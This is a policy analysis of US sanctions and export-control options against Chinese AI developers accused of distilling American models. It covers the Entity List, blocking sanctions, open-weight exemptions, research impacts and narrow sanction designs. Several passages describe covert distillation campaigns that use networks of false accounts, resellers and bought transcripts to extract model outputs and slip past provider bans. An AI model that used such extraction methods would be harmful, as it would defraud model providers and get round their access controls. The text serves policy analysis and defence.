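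Z.AI has been on the Entity List, the milder measure, since January 2025 and still publishes weights that Americans can download. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, called one of Z.AI's models the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. The agency almost certainly ran the model to reach that view. The Treasury has never imposed blocking sanctions on a major developer of open-weight models, so there is no comparable example of their effects.

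### Subsidiaries

Both measures can spread from a company to the businesses it owns, but they do so under different rules.

| Measure | Related companies it covers | How it covers them |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List in December 2026 | Only those Commerce names | One at a time |
| Entity List if the Affiliates Rule returns | Those at least half owned by listed parties | Automatically |
| House bill | "Affiliates", under a 50% ownership test | The review committee votes |
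| Senate bill | Subsidiaries at least half owned by an attacker | Commerce must add them |
| Blocking sanctions | Those at least half owned by blocked parties | Automatically |

Under the Treasury's 50% rule, in its present form since 2014, a company is blocked if blocked owners together hold at least 50% of it. If one blocked company owns 30% of a start-up and another owns 25%, Americans must treat the start-up as blocked even if the Treasury has never named it. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot AI in 2024, though later fundraising has probably reduced its share. Blocking Alibaba alone would not block Moonshot AI, but if Alibaba still held 36%, also blocking an investor with 14% would.

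The rule also applies through chains of ownership. Suppose a blocked company owns 60% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third. The Treasury treats the second company as blocked, so the third is blocked too, even though the first company's indirect stake in it is only 30%. Blocking Alibaba would also block an American subsidiary of the company, although the Senate bill's definitions would not let the government sanction that subsidiary for an attack of its own. The *South China Morning Post*, the Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba bought in 2016, would be blocked too, as long as Alibaba owned at least half of it.

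Commerce has traditionally treated a listed company's subsidiaries as separate companies. In September 2025, its Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but Commerce suspended the rule that November for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce with China. If Commerce listed Moonshot AI in December 2026, the listing would initially cover only the companies it named. In mid-January, it could also cover every subsidiary at least half owned by those companies, without any new decision about distillation.

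The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) covers an attacker's "subsidiary", while the U.S. House of Representatives bill covers an "affiliate", which can also be a parent or sister company. If a small Alibaba subsidiary had done the distilling, the House wording might require the committee to vote on Alibaba itself.

### Published weights and the export rules

The Entity List works through the export rules, so it doesn't restrict anything those rules leave out, such as published technology and software. Under section 734.7, software is published when its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination, for example by posting it on an open website.

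Commerce has applied this to model weights before. In January 2025 it wrote a rule to control the weights of the most powerful models, but the rule exempted any model whose weights had been published, in a provision that *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes. The Trump administration abandoned that rule a few months later, but section 734.7 is still in force. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it a "plausible out" even for Anthropic's Fable, a closed model, arguing that the software had been widely disseminated. K3 is a much easier case because anyone can have its weights.

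The exclusion matters more for what an American does with K3 after downloading it than for the download itself, which is an import. Suppose a researcher in Ohio fine-tunes K3 to read medical records. If she posts the new weights publicly, she has published them, and Moonshot AI can download them like anyone else. If she emails them only to Moonshot AI, she may be exporting unpublished software to a listed company, which would require a licence. Even harmless software would need one, because Commerce's listings usually cover even items that need no licence for other customers.

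### Informational materials

Section 734.7 does not apply to blocking sanctions, but IEEPA has its own exemption, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. It stops the President from using the Act to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", in any format. The law's non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. Under this exemption, Americans could keep reading the *South China Morning Post* even if its owner were under blocking sanctions. Both distillation bills would impose blocking sanctions under IEEPA, so the exemption would apply to those sanctions.

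It is uncertain whether the exemption covers model weights. A file of weights contains information in the ordinary sense, and Congress chose broad words. In 2020 two federal judges stopped the government from restricting TikTok under IEEPA, partly because the restrictions probably interfered with informational materials, namely the videos users shared. However, the examples in the law are all things that people read, watch or listen to, while people use a file of 2.8 trillion numbers to run a machine. The Treasury's Iran regulations also exclude from the exemption exports of software subject to the export rules.

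That last point may help the researcher in Ohio, since published weights aren't subject to the export rules. The exemption seems more likely than not to protect someone who downloads weights a company has already released to everyone, but no court has decided this. The Treasury applies the exemption only to works that are already finished, so the exemption would not cover an American company that paid Moonshot AI to build a special version of K3.

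### The Tornado Cash ruling

The closest precedent on sanctions and open software involves Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it. In August 2022 the Treasury put it under blocking sanctions because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued. Much of Tornado Cash consists of programs on a public blockchain that nobody, including the people who wrote them, can alter or switch off.

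In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for the users. IEEPA lets the government block property in which a foreign party has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can control or keep others from using. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

A downloaded copy of K3 partly resembles those programs, because Moonshot AI can't change it, recall it or stop its owner from running it. But Moonshot AI releases the weights under a licence and can sue people who break the terms, which suggests that it still has some rights in every copy. A judge could reasonably call those rights an interest in property. Taken literally, that reading would require the researcher in Ohio to freeze the file on her computer and report it to the Treasury. The Treasury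 seems very unlikely to insist on that, but *Van Loon* doesn't rule it out, because the decision concerned only programs that nobody controls and binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

The reaction to the sanctions may be more instructive than the ruling. GitHub, an American site where programmers share code, removed the source code of Tornado Cash and suspended its developers' accounts. About a month later the Treasury explained that Americans could copy, publish and teach the code, and GitHub restored it. For several weeks, Americans couldn't get the code on GitHub, even though the sanctions had never stopped them from reading it.

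### What a researcher may do

These rules give fairly clear answers for a company on the Entity List and less clear ones for a blocked company.

| May an American researcher... | If the company is on the Entity List | If the company is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Download weights it has already published? | Yes | Probably |
| Fine-tune them? | Yes | Probably, if this needs no new agreement with the company |
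| Report a bug to it? | Yes in public; a private report may need a licence | Probably in public; not privately without a licence |
| Co-write a paper with its staff? | Yes, if they intend to publish it | Not safely without a licence |
| Pay for its API? | Yes, but some prompts may need a licence | No |

Blocking rules normally forbid Americans from receiving goods or services from a blocked company, even free ones. A researcher who downloaded K3 from Moonshot AI's own website would have to rely on the exemption for informational materials. She would be safer with a copy that someone else had posted, or one she had downloaded before the sanctions, because neither would involve contact with Moonshot AI after it was blocked.

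Fine-tuning takes place on the researcher's own computer and involves the developer only through its licence. Many Chinese models have licences that let people modify the weights without asking permission. The House committees write that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A university would rarely be large enough to need one, but a big American company could not sign one with a blocked developer.

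A bug report on a public forum counts as published information, but a private report that includes unpublished technical details, such as a working fix, does not. When Commerce listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, it issued a temporary licence that expressly let people tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. Commerce's lawyers evidently thought some of these reports would otherwise have been illegal. Under blocking sanctions, helping a sanctioned AI company repair its model would be a service to that company and would require the Treasury's permission.

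Section 734.7 of the export rules treats a manuscript as published when its author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers and intends it to appear publicly. The researcher in Ohio could therefore write a paper with an engineer at a listed company, though she might need a licence to share private code that wasn't part of the paper. Blocking sanctions are much stricter, because the Treasury reads the exemption as excluding unfinished papers. The Treasury has long allowed Americans to collaborate on publications with people in Iran through a general licence, which people can rely on without applying. It would need to issue another to allow the same collaboration with Chinese AI companies.

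The Entity List does not stop Americans from buying from a listed company. But a customer who pays for the company's API also sends it prompts, and sending a prompt can be an export. Asking the company's model to summarise a newspaper article raises no problem, but pasting in an employer's unpublished chip design might require a licence. Blocking sanctions would make the payment itself illegal, whatever the prompt contained.

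### Cloud providers and hosting sites

An American cloud company that rents servers to a Chinese developer is in a more awkward position than a researcher. The Commerce Department traditionally held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer never received the hardware, but it has been moving away from that view.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule on overseas data centres depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. Data centres that use advanced American chips must therefore already find out who owns their larger customers. The rule applies to Chinese developers whether or not they are on the Entity List, so putting Moonshot AI on the list now would add less work for these data centres than it would have a year earlier.

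Commerce went further in June 2026 and told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time and disabled both models for all its customers. One customer with employees in Canada went to court. Mayer Brown (2026), in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, warns that if Commerce can regulate remote access like this, it could claim authority over many other services that foreigners use. An American company that let a listed developer's engineers use its models online could then need a licence too.

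Just Security accepts that a listing would create "meaningful screening and diligence burdens" for cloud providers, companies that resell API access and sites that host models. As the incident with Anthropic shows, these burdens can affect people far from the target, because a provider that can't tell restricted customers from others may have to cut off both.

Blocking sanctions would restrict hosting sites more than an Entity List listing would. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main site where developers share open models. It could keep a developer's weights online under an Entity List listing, but if the Treasury blocked the developer, it would have to stop giving the developer an account and storage. Hosting copies and modified versions uploaded by other users would involve no dealing with the developer, unless the copies count as its property.

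A different proposal would remove much of this uncertainty but leave hosts worse off. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would be based on a model's country of origin, so it could cover a Chinese developer that had never distilled anything. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

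### American products built on Chinese models

A sanction could now hurt many American companies that use Chinese models. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In 2026 they reached about 61% of usage among its top models, according to a second Lawfare article. The rise is very large, but the 61% figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole American market, because OpenRouter's customers can change models easily and often choose by price.

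Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). If the Treasury blocked Alibaba, Airbnb could probably keep running a version of Qwen it had already downloaded under a permissive licence. But it could not pay Alibaba for support or a custom version, and it could not be sure it had the right to use the next release.

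That could matter more than the loss of any one model. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) points out that businesses built on open models depend on those models getting better. A company that stayed with an old version of Qwen would slowly fall behind competitors that used Claude or GPT. The House committees say replacing a Chinese model can take months of work, and concede that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

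Even without a sanction, American companies have reasons to be nervous about using Chinese models. In April 2026 the same committees began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that they asked for the companies' communications with Chinese model providers and their reasons for choosing the models they used. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) shows that the inquiry extended to DoorDash in July, although the committees acknowledged in their letter that Chinese models can be cheaper and easier to customise. Although it was legal to download and use these models, a company that saw Airbnb investigated may decide not to use Qwen.

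### How much research depends on open weights

Researchers cannot run many experiments through an API because they need the model's weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a CSET study, examined more than 250 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. It identified eight broad ways researchers use models. Five are impossible without the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings also mostly require the weights. Only prompting works equally well through an API, and researchers did almost nothing else with closed models.

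Organisations in the United States contributed to 64% of the papers that needed weights, and Chinese organisations to 38%. (Some papers had authors from both countries.) This is good evidence that American research depends on open weights, but not that it depends on Chinese ones. The study counted 258 uses of particular model families. Only 17 involved Alibaba's Qwen models, while 174 involved Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral, which come from American and French companies. A Treasury block on Alibaba at the end of 2024 would not have affected most of these researchers.

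The sample stops at 2024, however, just before DeepSeek released R1. Chinese models have since overtaken American ones in monthly and total downloads from Hugging Face, according to a separate Just Security article. Downloads are a rough measure, because software often fetches the same model repeatedly. But a new version of the CSET study would very likely find many more papers that used Qwen or DeepSeek.

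Some of that research concerns safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that the release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. It also stresses that nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once people have copied it. A sanction couldn't recall such a model either, but it could make American safety researchers more reluctant to study it while criminals continued to use it.

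Research on distillation would suffer. The *s1* experiment, which showed how much a student can learn from a thousand examples, used a Qwen model as the student. To run the proposed test that needs only a student's weights, an investigator would have to download K3. If American universities barred their staff from using a sanctioned company's models, they would lose a good way to check whether the company had done what the government said.

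American developers also use Chinese models as teachers. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the Olmo models from Ai2, an American research institute, are "distilled from a mix of open and closed models". Nvidia's 2025 technical report on its Llama-Nemotron models names DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher. Nvidia can run R1 on its own machines, so a listing of DeepSeek would not stop it from using the model as a teacher. Blocking sanctions, however, would leave Nvidia with the same doubt about downloaded weights as the researcher in Ohio, though Nvidia has far more lawyers to deal with it.

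### Law and caution

Lambert argues that Western academics and smaller companies would lose most from a badly designed response to distillation. He does not expect Congress to ban open models outright. He fears that new laws would create grey areas and paperwork that small groups couldn't manage, until nearly all Chinese open-weight models had disappeared from American use. Building replacements and getting people to adopt them would take more than six months, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

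Lambert builds open models and has an interest in the outcome. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that self-interest on every side has kept the whole debate shallow. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a "lifeline" for academic research, including Artzi's own.

Neither bill names people who download models, and both exclude authorised training, so the researcher in Ohio could not be put under sanctions for using K3. But she would still have to obey sanctions on Moonshot AI, as every American would. The exclusion for authorised training would not exempt her, because it only limits who counts as an attacker. Neither bill's exceptions to blocking sanctions mention research.

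The Treasury and Commerce can issue licences that let everyone continue certain activities. Just Security, which favours sanctions, says they would need to do this to limit the disruption. A licence that clearly covered published weights would remove most of the doubt about downloading and fine-tuning, but neither bill requires the agencies to issue one.

Without such licences, blocking sanctions would legally cut Americans off from the company's API, its technical support, any licence they had to negotiate with it and most joint research with its staff. An Entity List listing would do much less harm, because it would mainly restrict private exchanges of software and technical information, and Americans could keep using the models. If a university banned a listed company's models completely, most of the harm would come from the university's caution rather than the law.

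That happened in 2019, after Commerce listed Huawei. IEEE, a large engineering association based in the United States, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from editorial boards. Within days, Commerce clarified the rules and IEEE readmitted the reviewers. The regulations had exempted manuscripts sent to reviewers since 2016. IEEE said it had wanted to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk.

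Such caution is often reasonable for the person deciding. The Treasury can fine people who break blocking sanctions without knowing it. A university lawyer who lets a laboratory use K3 gains nothing if all goes well and may take the blame if it doesn't. A large company can pay for a detailed legal opinion, while a doctoral student will probably pick another model. Lambert is therefore probably right about who would lose most, even though much of the loss would come from decisions that the law did not require. Commerce was able to correct IEEE's mistake within days because the ban was public and people complained. It could not do the same if a hundred universities each quietly told their researchers to avoid Chinese models.

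## Whether sanctions could be made narrow enough

Nobody in Washington is asking for sanctions on the student in Utrecht or new trouble for the researcher in Ohio, but supporters of sanctions disagree about how to avoid these results. Some of their designs would work much better than others. A narrow sanction must be triggered by conduct that officials can prove and leave ordinary research alone, and it should give distillers a reason to stop.

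### A trigger limited to deception

The most obvious fix to the two bills is to remove the condition about breach of contract. Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, proposes almost the same rule, which would sanction companies that set up networks of fake accounts but treat those that train on the open internet or open models as fair competitors. Sokhansanj also wants policy to target illegitimate access instead of distillation, mostly through better security and prosecutions.

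Deceptive access to a model is easier to prove than training on its outputs. A provider can use its records to show that an account used a false name, or that a banned customer returned under a different name, without anyone having to inspect a finished model. Officials would still have to link the accounts to a company.

A rule against deception would spare the student in Utrecht, who gave her real name. It might still cover the researchers in Shanghai who collected 5,000 answers for a paper, because they may well have got around OpenAI's ban on Chinese users. The rule would then treat them like Alibaba unless it also took account of scale.

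Fedasiuk makes the rule less clear by adding that the trigger should be based on the theft of American trade secrets. If the offence is fraud, the law should require proof of fraud rather than trade-secret theft. Otherwise, officials with excellent evidence of ten thousand false accounts could still lose the argument over whether Claude's answers were ever secret.

IAPS's amendment would avoid the trade secret problem by deeming any attacker whom officials identified under the House bill to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. This would help make the penalties of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act available, but only by excusing the government from proving the theft. Since the House bill counts an open breach of contract as an attack, the law could treat the student as a trade secret thief even though she took no secret. Sokhansanj fears that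 such a definition would also spread into private lawsuits.

### A minimum scale

Limiting sanctions to campaigns above a minimum number of exchanges would protect small projects. A threshold of 100,000 would cover DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February disclosure. It would exclude the Shanghai paper and experiments like *s1*, which needed only a thousand examples. Providers already count exchanges, so proving that a campaign exceeded the threshold is simple once they have worked out which accounts belong together.

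The trigger for sanctions would work better if it required deception as well as scale, because scale alone would also cover a safety tester who sends a million prompts.

A distiller could try to stay below the limit by buying 90,000 exchanges from each of ten resellers. The law could count everything that one company ordered, but officials would then have to trace all ten purchases. A threshold would also let through small, well-chosen sets of answers like the one in *s1*. That seems acceptable, because the campaigns that officials complain about are far larger, and a government that pursued every set of a thousand answers would mostly catch students.

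### Resellers and named individuals

The government could start by sanctioning the resellers who supply developers, rather than the developers themselves. Fedasiuk points out that the Commerce Department already puts companies on the Entity List for reshipping restricted goods, and could do the same to these resellers.

A case against a reseller is easier to prove than one against a developer. The reseller runs the accounts, so officials don't have to show who ordered the answers or trained on them. Chinese professors who use the service would lose cheap access to Claude, but they would not face sanctions themselves.

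Whether sanctions would change distillers' behavior is less certain. According to Just Security, within hours new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and a reseller can probably change its company name nearly as fast. But blocking sanctions, unlike account closures, would forbid American card companies and cloud providers to serve the operator. Fedasiuk expects only that distillers would have to use slower, costlier and smaller channels, which is a modest but realistic aim.

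The Just Security plan would also let the Treasury sanction individual executives, researchers and engineers who took part directly in a campaign. An engineer in Beijing may have no American assets to freeze, but sanctions orders usually also bar the person from entering the United States, which matters to someone who hopes to attend conferences or work there. Unlike a prosecution, sanctions don't require an arrest, but the Treasury would still have to identify the right person.

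It is hard to identify the right person to sanction, because metadata that identifies one engineer doesn't show who ran the other accounts. Junior staff may also have had little choice in taking part. Sanctions on the executives who approved a campaign would be fairer, but their names are less likely to appear in a provider's logs.

### Protecting research

Maldonado asks Congress for explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing, but these would be easy to draft too broadly. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two of the main suspects, publish their models' weights and many of their methods, so a broad protection for open-source development could cover them. A protection for universities could cover a laboratory that collects an American model's answers for a company.

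The best condition for exempting researchers is probably honest access. A researcher who uses her own name, or tells the provider what she is doing, would then be safe from sanctions whatever the terms of service say. If sanctions already applied only to deceptive access, most researchers would need no further protection, but safety testers who hide behind several accounts would. A safe harbour could protect testers who register their plan beforehand with a neutral body, such as a university ethics board, and do not train any model on the answers.

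A general licence could protect researchers who merely use a sanctioned company's models. The Treasury could issue it on the day it blocked a developer, allowing everyone to download, copy, modify and host the weights that the developer had already released. The licence should also cover private reports of security flaws. An article in Just Security says the agencies would also need to give American businesses time to wind down their dealings, and an earlier article there calls for an exception for talks on AI safety.

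A licence like this would weaken deterrence only slightly, since the developer would still lose its paying American customers and investors. Deciding whether to include future releases is harder. If the licence covers only old weights, American users' models will slowly go out of date. If it also covers new ones, the developer will keep much of its influence in the United States, which some officials want to reduce for reasons unrelated to distillation.

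IAPS proposes barring federal agencies from using any model made by an "entity of concern", except for national security and research. But that label covers any company based in China, even one that has never distilled a model, so the ban is more a procurement rule than a penalty for distillation.

### Showing the evidence and hearing the reply

The public summary of evidence that Maldonado proposes would be more useful if the accused company could answer it. Officials might send the company the summary 60 days before a decision, then publish its reply with the reasons for the decision. A company that had only bought transcripts could show that it never queried Claude, and one whose employee had privately resold access could produce the employment records.

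The usual objection is that notice defeats the penalty. A company that expects to lose access to American chips will buy as many as it can in those 60 days, and one that expects blocking sanctions will move its money. Commerce could avoid this by listing the company first, hearing its reply soon afterwards, and deciding again by a fixed date. This is less fair to an innocent company than giving notice, but much fairer than an open-ended listing based on secret evidence.

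Fedasiuk would go further and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or an equivalent independent body, learn to verify distillation attacks itself. A published test for distinguishing a covert distillation campaign from training on public data would also help companies that want to comply.

The table shows how each design would treat three cases if Congress added only that design to the House bill. The university in the table is the one in Utrecht, which trains a small model under its own name but in violation of the provider's terms.

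| Design | Company with thousands of false accounts | The university | Buyer of answers that others collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception as the trigger | Covered | Spared | Spared unless it ordered or knew of the deception |
| Minimum scale | Covered | Spared | Depends on whether bought answers count |
| Resellers as the target | Loses suppliers but faces no penalty | Spared | Loses suppliers but faces no penalty |
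| Individuals as the target | Its staff face penalties | Spared unless officials name its researchers | Its staff are hard to reach |
| Research safe harbour | Covered, unless it qualifies as an open developer | Spared | No change |
| General licence for weights | Covered, but others can use its models | Still an attacker | No change |
| Evidence summary and reply | Covered, with published reasons | Can explain itself, but the breach still counts | Can show that it sent no queries |
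| Warning and removal | Covered if it carries on | Can stop in time | Can change supplier in time |

The hardest case is a developer that buys other people's conversations with a model instead of attacking the model directly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that such purchases remain hard to catch. Fedasiuk concedes that a determined developer could hide its distillation by using resellers or data-labelling firms in third countries.

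Limiting sanctions to developers that knowingly bought transcripts obtained through false accounts would partly solve the problem. If officials publicly warned that a vendor's transcripts came from such accounts, a developer that bought from it afterwards could not claim ignorance. But the developer could switch to a vendor that officials had not named, and officials would have to keep their warnings up to date.

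### A penalty in stages

The most detailed plan for using existing powers is the one in Just Security, which dates from March 2026. It has three phases.

Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on the Entity List and by default refuse licences to supply them. In January 2026 the government began to consider sales of certain advanced chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, and a listing would close that route to the three companies.

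In the second phase, the President would issue a new order under IEEPA. It would stop American cloud companies from renting computing power to the listed developers for training, and allow the Treasury to block the individuals and resellers involved. The government would also seek limits on American investment in the developers. The third phase would follow only if the developers continued covert distillation. It would impose full blocking sanctions on the companies and give the government the power to penalise foreign cloud providers that helped them.

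The argument for imposing sanctions in stages is that a government that starts with its heaviest penalty provokes retaliation and has nothing left to threaten. Each stage should set conditions for easing the pressure, such as verifiable commitments to end the distillation campaigns and dismantle the false accounts.

The first two phases are in an odd sequence if the aim is to keep sanctions narrow. The plan restricts three whole companies first, and the resellers and responsible individuals later. A practical reason for this is that the Entity List already exists and the new order doesn't. But Commerce could put resellers on the Entity List at once, as Fedasiuk suggests, and leave the developers for the next phase.

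The conditions for removal would also be hard to check. A provider can see that a known network of accounts is no longer active, but it can't easily tell whether the developer has stopped distilling, has learned to hide it better, or now buys transcripts. An outside audit of training data would show which, though a Chinese company might be unwilling or unable to allow one. A workable condition might be a year without a newly attributed campaign and a public commitment by the company.

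A promise to remove a company from the Entity List has little effect if the company doesn't believe it. Removal needs a unanimous vote, so a single department could block it. The departments would therefore have to agree on the conditions for removal before listing the company, and publish them with the listing.

### May or shall

The House bill lets the President impose blocking sanctions, while the Senate bill requires them unless the President signs a waiver. An article in Just Security, published before the Senate bill, favors the first approach. Discretion lets the President delay sanctions, make them conditional on the company's behavior, or combine them with diplomacy, all of which a mandatory trigger rules out. If the aim is to change what Moonshot AI does next year, the President needs to be able to offer it something in return for stopping.

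This argument assumes that companies believe the threat, but the shelved listing of DeepSeek gives them reason to doubt it. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, writes that the administration also held off responding to distillation after American companies signed an open letter against sweeping restrictions. Companies may conclude that Washington will always put some other goal ahead of acting against distillation.

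The best case for mandatory sanctions is that a rule binding the President is more believable than a threat the President can trade away for soybean purchases. A mandatory rule also treats similar cases the same way, so a large, well-connected company can't negotiate an exemption that a small one would never get.

The Senate bill's waiver restores much of the discretion that mandatory penalties remove, which weakens the case for making them mandatory. A more serious problem is that officials may misattribute a campaign. A mandatory penalty would then freeze the wrong company's bank account, and neither bill gives the company a hearing first. Mandatory penalties make sense only where the finding is very reliable.

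Congress could instead require the President to decide within 90 days of each finding whether to impose a penalty, and to publish the reasons for acting or not acting. That would make quiet inaction harder while still letting the President use the possibility of a penalty in negotiations.

### Whether a threat would work

FDD Action, which supports the House bill, says that its penalties would make distillation attacks cost more than they yield. That is the right test, with one addition. A company also has to believe that it would avoid the penalty by stopping. A threat therefore deters only if

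(p₁ − p₀) × C > B

where p₁ is the chance of a sanction if the company keeps distilling, p₀ is the chance if it stops, C is what the sanction would cost it and B is what distillation is worth to it.

Suppose distillation is worth $50 million to a developer and a sanction would cost it $400 million. If the developer sees a 30% chance of a sanction when it distils and none when it doesn't, the threat is worth $120 million and should work. But suppose it thinks that Washington might well punish it anyway, for its military customers or as a move in a trade dispute, and puts p₀ at 25%. Stopping then saves it only 5% of $400 million, or $20 million, and it will carry on. (The figures are invented.)

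If every large Chinese developer expects to end up on the Entity List eventually, none has much reason to close its false accounts. This is an argument for keeping distillation sanctions separate from the US government's other objections to Chinese AI.

### The Zhipu listing

The Commerce Department put one of the accused companies, Zhipu (now Z.AI), on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the company had distilled billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026.

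The listing didn't prevent distillation, but it is a poor test of deterrence because Commerce had not listed Z.AI for distilling and had not offered to remove it for stopping. In the formula, p₁ and p₀ were both 1 for that penalty. Z.AI could still fear blocking sanctions, but nobody had clearly threatened to impose them for distillation before the summer of 2026, so it had little to lose by distilling.

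Z.AI got access to Claude by hiding its identity. A listing restricts what exporters may send to the company, but it doesn't give Anthropic any new way to recognise an account under a false name.

Z.AI also seems to have kept access to American chips abroad after the US listed it, since The Business Times reported that the November limits on overseas computing might delay its next flagship model. Just Security reports that developers have got round listings by renting computing power through intermediaries, using data centres in Southeast Asia, and even physically carrying their training data there. It also reports that some Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Z.AI sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a year after the US listed it.

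A listing would do more harm to a company that depends more on American customers, investors or suppliers. Alibaba has shares trading in New York and customers around the world, so the threat against it is far stronger than anything Z.AI faced. Sanctions on Alibaba would also do the most damage to bystanders and to relations with Beijing.

### The incentives on the Chinese side

A more general objection is that American penalties don't address the reasons Chinese companies distil. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes how local governments in China compete to subsidise AI developers. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't. When Washington restricts foreign chips, companies depend more on subsidised Chinese ones, which gives them more reason to follow the state's priorities.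 They then look for capabilities wherever they can find them, including in American models. Distillation leads to calls for tighter controls, and the cycle starts again.

The argument is a good reason not to answer distillation with ever more chip controls. It applies less well to a narrow sanction on resellers or fraud, which needn't restrict chips. Sun also admits that it is unresolved whether the subsidies drive distillation or companies do it simply because American models are easy to access.

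Sun adds that if deterrence did end distillation, companies would turn to their own research, open models and licensed technology. That would be a success for people who object to fraud but a disappointment for those who want to hold China back, because sanctions narrow enough to spare honest competition can't be expected to stop China from competing.

### Countermeasures and the talks in Chengdu

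China's government has promised to respond but has not said how. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the commerce ministry called the American approach "AI hegemony" on 27 July 2026 and said that China would take "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially undermined its interests. On the same day, the ministry protested against a new American tariff of 12.5% on Chinese goods, so distillation was only one of the disputes between the two governments that week.

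Just Security points out that Chinese retaliation against American AI companies would achieve little, since they do little business in China. Restrictions on critical minerals would hurt far more, because the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. China has done this before, announcing sweeping new controls on rare earths in October 2025, about ten days after Commerce extended the Entity List to subsidiaries. Within about a month, both governments suspended their measures for a year.

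This makes a narrow sanction more attractive. The ministry's warning concerned actions that substantially undermine China's interests, a description that would certainly cover blocking Alibaba but hardly the listing of five resellers. Just Security similarly advises Washington to tie each step to documented conduct instead of strategic rivalry.

American and Chinese officials also had a chance to talk in Chengdu in July 2026, but the dispute continued. The American agencies published their accusations in September, and the ministry again threatened countermeasures. The ministry's July statement had asked for more dialogue on AI, and a modest agreement might be possible even though Beijing rejects the charge of distillation. China could act against resellers that use stolen cards or false identities without admitting anything about Moonshot AI, and Washington could agree to show its evidence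 privately before listing a developer.

### Measures that need no sanctions

Fedasiuk calls sanctions "a backstop for fraud, not the first line of defense against it", and says that American companies have left their services "embarrassingly porous". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, would treat distillation as a breach of the terms of use and settle it in court. Sobolik replies that individual lawsuits are inadequate against an effort on this scale. An American court also can't easily collect money from a company in Beijing. Defences within a provider's own systems don't depend on the American or Chinese government.

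Identity checks are the simplest measure. A provider can ask large customers for company records and watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, as the three agencies advise. Checks make false accounts more expensive, but they also prevent anonymous use and burden honest people who lack the right papers, such as a programmer without a registered company. A reseller can still pay real people to open accounts in their own names. Checking only customers who buy very large volumes would therefore be sensible, and would leave most students alone.

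Providers could also catch more distillers by sharing information. A network that spreads its queries over Claude, GPT and Gemini may look ordinary to each company separately. The companies have shared some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that they held back because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The government addressed a similar problem in 2014 by stating that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress followed with a statute in 2015. Just Security recommends the same two steps for distillation.

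Antitrust law guards against a real risk, however. If three competitors share a list of suspects, a start-up that one of them flags by mistake could lose access to every leading model at once. A good exemption would cover technical signs of fraud, such as addresses and payment patterns, but not prices or customers' business plans. It should also require each provider to make its own decision about an account. IAPS likewise wants any change to preserve competition and privacy. The guidance bill that Johnson reported on in October is milder and would leave the drafting to the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

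The strongest recent evidence for technical defences comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The company says early evidence suggests its new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent.

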